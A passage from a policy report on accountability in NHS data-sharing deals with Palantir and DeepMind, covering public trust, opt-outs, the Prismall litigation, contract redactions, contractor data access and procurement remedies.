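The evidence here is weak. The dispute didn't stop hospitals from joining, and 168 trusts have signed up, according to the Department of Health and Social Care. But Democracy for Sale obtained figures, published in *Ditch Palantir's £330m NHS contract, MPs and campaigners tell Burnham*, showing that staff at 54 of the 139 live trusts had never logged in to a suite of clinical apps that Palantir built. This is a narrower measure than Good Law Project's count of 29 trusts that had not used the system at all.

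Frith wrote that mistrust was eroding health professionals' support. But Democracy for Sale's investigation also found staff who called the software slow and clunky, and many people avoid a program for that reason alone. NHS England could ask the 54 trusts why nobody there has logged in, and publish the answers.

Doctors have affected data sharing more directly through their union. In May 2026 the BMA urged GPs to stop sharing patient data outside their practices (Tonkin, 2026). The dispute was over the GPs' contract, but the union expected patient groups to welcome the tactic because of Palantir and the UK Biobank breach. That same month the BMA complained that nobody had told GPs which company would run the planned Single Patient Record (BMA, 2026). Ministers were already facing questions about Palantir over the project, although the company might not be involved.

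### What has reduced opposition

Hardly anyone has tested remedies against each other, so most of the evidence comes from seeing where each one failed.

Advance notice works best when the benefit is obvious. Among people who had heard about the Single Patient Record, 51% said the news made them more supportive of using patient data and 17% said it didn't. Public support is harder to win for research databases, and Understanding Patient Data found that stories about risks reached an audience 110 times larger than stories about benefits.

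Incomplete notice may be worse than none. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHS England admitted its paperwork had not disclosed that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data. The admission gave people who had believed the paperwork a reason to doubt later documents.

A working opt-out gives cautious people an alternative to campaigning. In the 2026 tracker, 64% of those who said they had opted out were confident in the NHS's data protections, compared with 52% of all respondents. But 27% of respondents thought they had opted out, when the official rate was 5.6%. England also runs a separate opt-out for records held by GPs. In 2021, when the issue was GP records alone, the national opt-out rate roughly doubled while the GP rate rose by only a quarter, probably because many people filled in the wrong form.

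Even the official adviser, the National Data Guardian, has struggled to explain the system. In July 2026 the Guardian deleted a passage on how the opt-out relates to the Palantir platform because it might have caused confusion (National Data Guardian, 2026). The Department of Health and Social Care is reviewing the opt-out. It should at least let people see what they have chosen and tell them plainly if a choice doesn't cover the project that worries them.

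Public panels are popular in principle, and 74% of people in a 2020 survey wanted the public to have a say in how the NHS uses data. Their record is harder to judge because few organisations evaluate what the panels change, according to Understanding Patient Data. Officials can make a panel more credible by publishing its advice, including any they rejected, beside the final decision.

Analyzing data inside a secure data environment protects against leaks and copying. That wasn't enough to keep Foresight going, even though researchers trained it inside one on de-identified records. Doctors objected to a new use of data that patients had provided for another purpose, which computer security can't address.

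**Published lists of data users** help only if they make clear how the data is being used. NHS England kept a register of data uses, but medConfidential (2025) complained to the regulator that the only relevant entry didn't describe Foresight. If the entry had read "training a generative AI model on GP records", the doctors' committee could have objected before the work began, when the plan was easier to change.

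Explicit consent may protect a project better than any of these. UK Biobank's participants volunteered, and only small numbers withdrew after the breach. In Iceland, deCODE recruited most adults as volunteers after 20,000 people had opted out of its presumed-consent database. But volunteers are a skewed sample too. Only about one in twenty of the people UK Biobank invited took part, and they were healthier than the general population, so a planner who relied on them alone could make larger errors than in the admissions example.

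A citizens' jury faced this choice over the use of lung cancer patients' records in radiotherapy research. According to *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy*, it chose an "informed opt-out", which lets researchers include everyone who doesn't refuse, provided that patients know about it. For an AI partnership, that would mean telling people before the transfer which company will see their records, whether it may keep a model trained on them, and how to refuse. If the purpose later changes, as it did with Foresight, the public body would have to tell them again.

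## Deciding who is answerable, and enforcing it

Telling patients who will see their records does little good if nobody can enforce what they were told. In a typical British data deal, four parties share responsibility, and each can plausibly blame another.

| Who | What they answer for | Where the gap opens |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Policy, directions to public bodies and the largest contract decisions | Parliament can embarrass a minister but can't compensate a patient |
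| Public body, as controller | The legal basis, informing people and supervising the company | The regulator rarely fines public bodies |
| Company, as processor | Following instructions and keeping data secure | If the instructions were unlawful, most of the blame goes to the public body |
| Subcontractors | Duties the company passes on to them | Patients may not know they are involved |

The health secretary is at the top of the chain for the Palantir contract and can give NHS England legally binding directions about data, according to the statutory guidance *NHS England's protection of patient data*. At the bottom, data protection law requires a processor (the supplier) to get permission from the controller (the customer) before hiring a subcontractor, and makes the processor liable to the controller if the subcontractor fails. Patients aren't party to any of the contracts and normally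 can't enforce them.

### Why the regulator left DeepMind alone

All of the Information Commissioner's 2017 findings were against the Royal Free. The law at the time put its duties on the data controller, so the Commissioner had almost no legal means of acting against DeepMind after classing it as a processor.

Processors have had their own legal duties since 2018. The ICO first fined one in March 2025, when Advanced, which supplies software to the NHS, paid £3.07 million for security failings that came to light after a ransomware attack in 2022. A processor that uses records for its own purposes becomes a controller, with a controller's liability.

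These changes deal with companies that are careless or dishonest. They do less about cases like the Royal Free, where the public body asked for something unlawful and the company carried it out securely. A processor must warn its customer if it thinks an instruction breaks the law, but the customer still decides. Since 2022 the ICO has also mostly reprimanded public bodies instead of fining them, because fines take money from public services. This protects patients, but it gives both sides of such a deal little reason to fear enforcement.

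### Why 1.6 million patients could not sue together

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind for about 1.6 million people without asking them to sign up. English court rules allow this if everyone represented has "the same interest" in the claim. Prismall dropped a first claim under data protection law in January 2022, after the Supreme Court had rejected a similar case about Google's tracking of iPhone users. The second claim, that April, was for misuse of private information, which has a two-stage test:

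1. The person must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, given all the circumstances, and the intrusion must be serious enough to matter.
2. That expectation must outweigh the defendant's reasons for using the information.

Both stages depend on each person's circumstances, but a representative claim has to leave those out. Prismall's lawyers accepted that they could seek only damages that every member of the group would be due, which meant the amount due to the member with the weakest case.

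In *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), High Court judge Heather Williams had to assess the claim on the facts of a hypothetical patient. This patient went to a Royal Free hospital once and left without seeing a clinician. The record held a name, part of an address and little or nothing about the illness, and the patient had already posted about the visit on social media. DeepMind stored the record securely for up to a year before needing it, and nobody opened it.

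The judge decided that this patient had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, or of winning more than nominal damages. Since some members had no claim, the group did not share the same interest. Adding facts about sicker patients would have strengthened the case, but the claim would then have failed because the members' circumstances differed.

Most real patients were nothing like the hypothetical one. The Linklaters audit had found that the data contained an average of more than 100 messages about each patient, but the average is irrelevant under this test. If 1% of the 1.6 million patients had worthless claims and the rest could each have won £500, the representative claim would fail because of those 16,000 people, even though the other 1,584,000 would be owed £792 million.

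A bigger group makes this worse because it is more likely to include someone with a trivial record. The judge refused Prismall's request for a chance to narrow the group. Nobody knew who most of the patients were or what their records contained, so there was no practical way to leave out those whose illness was already public.

The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in December 2024. It accepted that patients normally, though not always, have a reasonable expectation of privacy in identifiable medical notes (UK Human Rights Blog, *Misuse of private information*, 2024). It added that a representative claim of this kind was "always going to be very difficult to bring".

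The courts had a sound reason, since a defendant shouldn't have to pay people it hasn't wronged. But as a result, a company that takes a whole hospital's records is better protected than one that takes only the records of, say, an HIV clinic, where even the weakest claim would be serious.

The case also brought out facts that the regulators had not published. According to Google's witness, a doctor who helped develop Streams, DeepMind built the app with invented patients. Only the final safety tests used real records, from roughly 200 to 300 people whom the kidney team was already treating. The High Court accepted this account for the purposes of the hearing and decided that those tests were direct care, contrary to the National Data Guardian's view. It thought the transfer of everyone's records some 16 months before the launch was arguably not direct care. If the witness's account is right,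 it is the hospital's best defence of the testing, but also good evidence that DeepMind received the other records far too early.

### What patients can still do

The judgment didn't rule out claims by individual patients. But someone with a strong case must pay for a lawyer to win what may be a small sum, and the usual six-year time limit has almost certainly passed for the 2015 transfer. People affected by a future deal have somewhat better options:

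- They can each join a group claim that the court manages together. Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal dismisses representative action under CPR 19.8* (2025) also suggests narrower groups, or a first trial on the common questions and later ones on individual damages.
- They can authorise a non-profit organisation to sue for them under Article 80 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law. In June 2026 the High Court refused to strike out the first such claim, which Good Law Project had brought against the political party Reform, according to 11KBW's *Andrew Sharland KC successful before the High Court*. The organisation has to be active in data protection, but this need not be its stated purpose (Panopticon's *Representative Actions under the UK GDPR* (2026)).
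- They can sue under data protection law, which may not require the harm to be serious. The Supreme Court heard arguments on this in October 2026, in a case about 432 police officers whose pension statements went to old addresses (UK Supreme Court's *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited*).

All three work only for people who know about the deal and act. If 1% of the Royal Free's patients had signed up, DeepMind would have faced 16,000 claimants instead of 1.6 million.

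Britain has a class action procedure that covers everyone who doesn't opt out, but only for breaches of competition law, as Out-Law's *New law reform project could trigger opt-out consumer class actions* (2026) points out. Patients could therefore use it if a company with a monopoly overcharged them, but not if the company misused their records. A law reform project is considering whether to extend the procedure to consumer claims.

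### The contract with 417 blank pages

Nobody can enforce contract terms they can't read. NHS England published its Palantir contract just before Christmas 2023 with 417 of the 586 pages, or 71%, completely blanked out. Digital Health News reported that the hidden parts included details of key staff and their responsibilities, and a section on protecting personal data. NHS England had also blanked out three-quarters of its contract with IQVIA, which supplies the tool that removes patients' names.

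Good Law Project sent a legal letter challenging the redactions in Palantir's NHS data contract. NHS England agreed to publish fuller versions, missed its own deadline of 11 March 2024, and had published them by 28 March, the same month the contract started. In *A win in the fight for transparency over Palantir’s NHS data contract* (2024), Good Law Project said it was still unclear how the NHS would use patients' data. A public body can fairly hide security details and some prices, but it is hard to see why a supplier's duties towards patients' data should be confidential.

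### Who could see identifiable records

The next dispute was about whether the published documents were true. In May 2026 the press obtained an internal NHS England briefing on the National Data Integration Tenant, the part of the platform where NHS England collects some identifiable records before removing the identities. A new administrator role would let outside staff, including Palantir's, skip case-by-case approval, according to The Next Web's *NHS England gives Palantir contractors broader access to patient data* (2026). The *Financial Times* said the briefing described "unlimited access". NHS England and Palantir replied that strict controls remained in place.

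The official privacy assessment had said that only NHS staff could see identifiable records there. Both the ICO and the National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, had reviewed it. Byrne learned from the media that others could see the records too, and asked for an explanation.

NHS England admitted the error and apologised in its *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification*. Three Palantir engineers had administrator access, and on 15 June another 33 engineers from various suppliers had access limited to particular projects. They could see identifiable records but did not routinely do so, and an NHS England team inspected the logs every month. The area held only a few datasets, such as cancer waiting times.

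This was much less alarming than "unlimited access" to the nation's medical records, and nobody has produced evidence that an engineer misused the records. Accountability still failed, because the two watchdogs had checked a document that was wrong. In July the National Data Guardian said she could not independently verify whether the access was necessary. Her office has no power to investigate or enforce.

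### Greece's free agreement

Greece's digital ministry signed an agreement with Palantir on 24 March 2020, early in the pandemic. Palantir charged nothing, so there was no spending for anyone to notice, and the government did not publish the text. That September the minister signed a three-month extension with all other terms unchanged, according to a letter from Palantir (2020).

On 17 December 2020, six days before the extension was due to end, the digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2020) asked the Greek data protection authority to investigate. The authority can demand any document it needs, even confidential ones. That power is stronger than anything a British campaigner has, but it is of little use if the authority learns of an agreement only when it is nearly over.

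### Why a memorandum gives outsiders nothing to enforce

Under English law, an agreement is binding only if the parties meant to create legal obligations, and a memorandum of understanding usually states that they did not. If a company doesn't deliver research it promised in such a memorandum, the government can't sue for breach of contract. Citizens and rival companies can't enforce the memorandum either. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders enforce a contract that gives them that right, but it doesn't apply to a memorandum that isn't legally binding.

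DeepMind's five-year memorandum with the Royal Free, from January 2016, is typical. It lists areas the parties "may be keen to explore" and records that DeepMind wanted to make the hospital an "Anchor Partner" and a key site for future projects. A rival could not object that the hospital had favoured DeepMind, because the hospital had not yet bought anything.

Such a document creates no rights, but it can still be useful as evidence. In Prismall's case, the judge took account of the wider plans in the memorandum when she considered why DeepMind wanted the records. A citizen who obtains a memorandum through a freedom of information request can use it to show what the parties intended.

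### What a rival company can do, and by when

Rivals have stronger remedies once the public body buys something, but most of them expire quickly. The table lists the main ones available in England under the Procurement Act 2023 and competition law.

| Remedy | Time limit | What the rival can get |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge an award before signature | Usually at least eight working days after the public body announces the award | An automatic pause, and possibly a new decision |
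| Challenge a breach of the procurement rules | 30 days after the rival knew or should have known, which a judge can extend to three months at most | Usually damages if the contract is already signed |
| Ask a court to cancel a contract signed without the required notice | 30 days after finding out, and no more than six months after signature | Cancellation, unless the public interest outweighs it |
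| Sue a dominant company for abusing its position | Generally six years | Damages or an order to stop |
| Complain to the Competition and Markets Authority | None | An investigation, if the authority chooses to open one |

The eight-day pause before signature is the most valuable protection, because a rival that challenges the deal later will probably get money at best, while the favoured company gets the data and the experience. To use the pause, a small company needs to have lawyers ready before the announcement.

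Secrecy also uses up the time available for a legal challenge. NHS England announced Palantir's award in November 2023, under older rules that set a 30-day limit, and that limit had nearly run out when the redacted contract appeared. A company that spotted a problem in the fuller text in March 2024 would have had to persuade a judge that its 30 days began only then.

Some arrangements give rivals no chance to demand a competition. The procurement rules mostly don't apply to central government purchases below about £135,000, such as a £1 trial. An extension that the original notice allowed for also doesn't count as a new award. The NHS platform's notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, listed its extension options, so rivals couldn't demand a new competition when ministers used the first one.

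A rival has more time to bring a claim under competition law but must prove more. It must show that the company dominates a market and has abused its position, and winning a government contract fairly is not an abuse. Slaughter and May's *Class actions in England and Wales 2026* reports that the opt-out procedure for competition claims is only now producing its first settlements and full judgments, a decade after it began. A start-up can't wait that long. For most rivals, the practical choice is to watch for notices and object within days.

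### Terms that close the gaps

A public body can write most of the missing accountability into the contract. The evidence that these terms work is uneven.

Full publication has the best record. The Royal Free and DeepMind replaced their 2015 agreement within seven months of *New Scientist* revealing it. But the NHS privacy assessment was wrong even though it was public, so outsiders also need a way to check what actually happens.

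NHS England already keeps access logs, but its own staff read them, and a leaked briefing, rather than the logs, exposed a mistake about contractors. An independent body could receive a copy of the logs that neither the supplier nor NHS England can edit, and publish monthly figures for how many people from each company opened identifiable records. This should work in principle, but none of the large NHS deals has tried it. Estonia's Data Tracker is the closest working example, though its coverage is incomplete.

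**Audit rights** are common, and the law already requires data processors to allow inspections, but their value depends on whether anyone uses them and who picks the auditor. The Linklaters audit established useful facts, but the Royal Free commissioned it only because the ICO required one, and the National Data Guardian rejected the audit's legal test. A contract can set the date of the first audit and let the regulator choose the auditor.

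A deletion certificate is a company's signed statement that it has destroyed the data, and it is weak protection on its own. Facebook accepted such assurances about the user data that had reached the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but in 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed. Google's witness said that DeepMind deleted Royal Free records from before about November 2014 when the hospital asked, and that a second large deletion followed in 2019. This may well be true, but it is the company's own account. The certificate should come with an inspection and cover trained models as well as records. Regulators can demand that models be deleted, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 when it made the photo app Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

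**Naming responsible officials** costs nothing, but the NHS has not done it consistently. NHS England's *National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT) System Level Security Policy* (2025) names a system owner but has a question mark in place of the senior official responsible for information risk. In the published privacy assessment, the owner's name is blacked out as personal information. Junior staff deserve that protection, but a senior official who approves access to patients' records should expect to sign for it publicly. There is little direct evidence that naming people prevents mistakes. British banks have had to name the managers responsible for each area since 2016, and most told their regulator that behaviour had improved, though they had an interest in saying so.

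Penalties need a fixed amount, because ordinary damages may come to nothing when a supplier misuses public records, as in Singapore. English courts will enforce a fixed sum unless it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. The ICO's action against Advanced shows that a regulator can fine a processor, but the case took more than two and a half years and concerned security. There is no public record of the Royal Free or NHS England collecting a penalty from DeepMind or Palantir, so we can mostly only guess whether the threat of one changes a supplier's behaviour.

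**A duty to re-tender** works only if it has a date. NHS England promised a full procurement in June 2020 and took more than three years to complete it. The fixed term of Palantir's current contract worked better, because it forced ministers to make a public decision in 2026. Good Law Project reported that Frith admitted that year to an "over-dependence" on one supplier. But the fixed term didn't produce a competition in time. A stronger clause would let the public body extend the contract only if it had already opened the tender for the next one.
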